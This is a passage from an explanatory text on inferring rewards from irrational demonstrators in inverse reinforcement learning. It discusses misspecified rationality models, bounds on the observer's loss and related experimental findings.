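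Their experiments gave better results than these bounds suggest. In gridworlds and in a game where the player lands a spacecraft, the error in the reward fell steadily as the model approached the demonstrator's real policy. The same happened when the demonstrator was a policy trained to imitate ten people, who tended to crash because they did not allow for gravity. The reward in each experiment had only one unknown number, such as the position of the landing pad, which left little room for the ambiguities that arise with richer rewards.

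This seems to contradict Shah and colleagues, whose best predictor of behaviour inferred almost useless rewards, and Milli and Dragan, who found that a better predictive model of teachers did not improve inference. But Hong and colleagues compare the two policies *under the true reward*. A model can predict behaviour well by combining a wrong planner with a wrong reward, yet still diverge widely from the demonstrator under the true reward. A researcher who doesn't know the true reward cannot measure that divergence, which is another reason to collect some behaviour with known rewards.

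Villin and colleagues show that the observer's regret approaches the demonstrator's own loss of return, at the usual rate, if a single reward close to the true one explains the demonstrator's behaviour in every environment. A wrong β fits this assumption because it is equivalent to multiplying the reward by the ratio of the true β to the assumed one. Myopia generally does not, because how much a myopic demonstrator seems to value a reward depends on how far away the reward is, which varies between environments.

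### Does irrationality still help?

An observer with the wrong model of an irrational demonstrator can easily lose some of the extra information it provides. In the two-action example, where θ is 1 or 2, suppose the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1 but the observer assumes β = 2. A demonstrator with θ = 2 then behaves exactly as the observer expects from one with θ = 1, so the observer becomes increasingly certain that θ = 1. After 100 actions, its expected loss over both rewards is more than 9 bits. If it had watched a rational demonstrator and modelled it correctly, it would have learned nothing and its loss would have stayed at 1 bit.

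An observer can limit this risk by considering several planners at once. If it gives the true planner a prior probability of w, independently of θ, its expected loss is at most

H(θ | ξ) + log(1/w)

however much data it sees. This follows from the same identity: the probability that the observer gives to the true reward is at least the probability it gives to the true reward and the true planner together. With eight equally likely planners that include the true one, uncertainty about the planner costs at most 3 bits. In the last example, an observer that considers β = 1 and β = 2 equally likely loses at most 1 bit more than one that knows β. No such limit applies if the true planner is missing from the list, which is the likely situation with real people.

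Irrational behaviour can therefore contain more information about the reward, but an observer needs a good enough model of the demonstrator to extract it. Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act irrationally when they demonstrate a task, for example by planning only a few steps ahead. The observer would then know at least one of their biases. However, people would still have other biases, and Chan and colleagues did not test whether anyone can follow such an instruction consistently.
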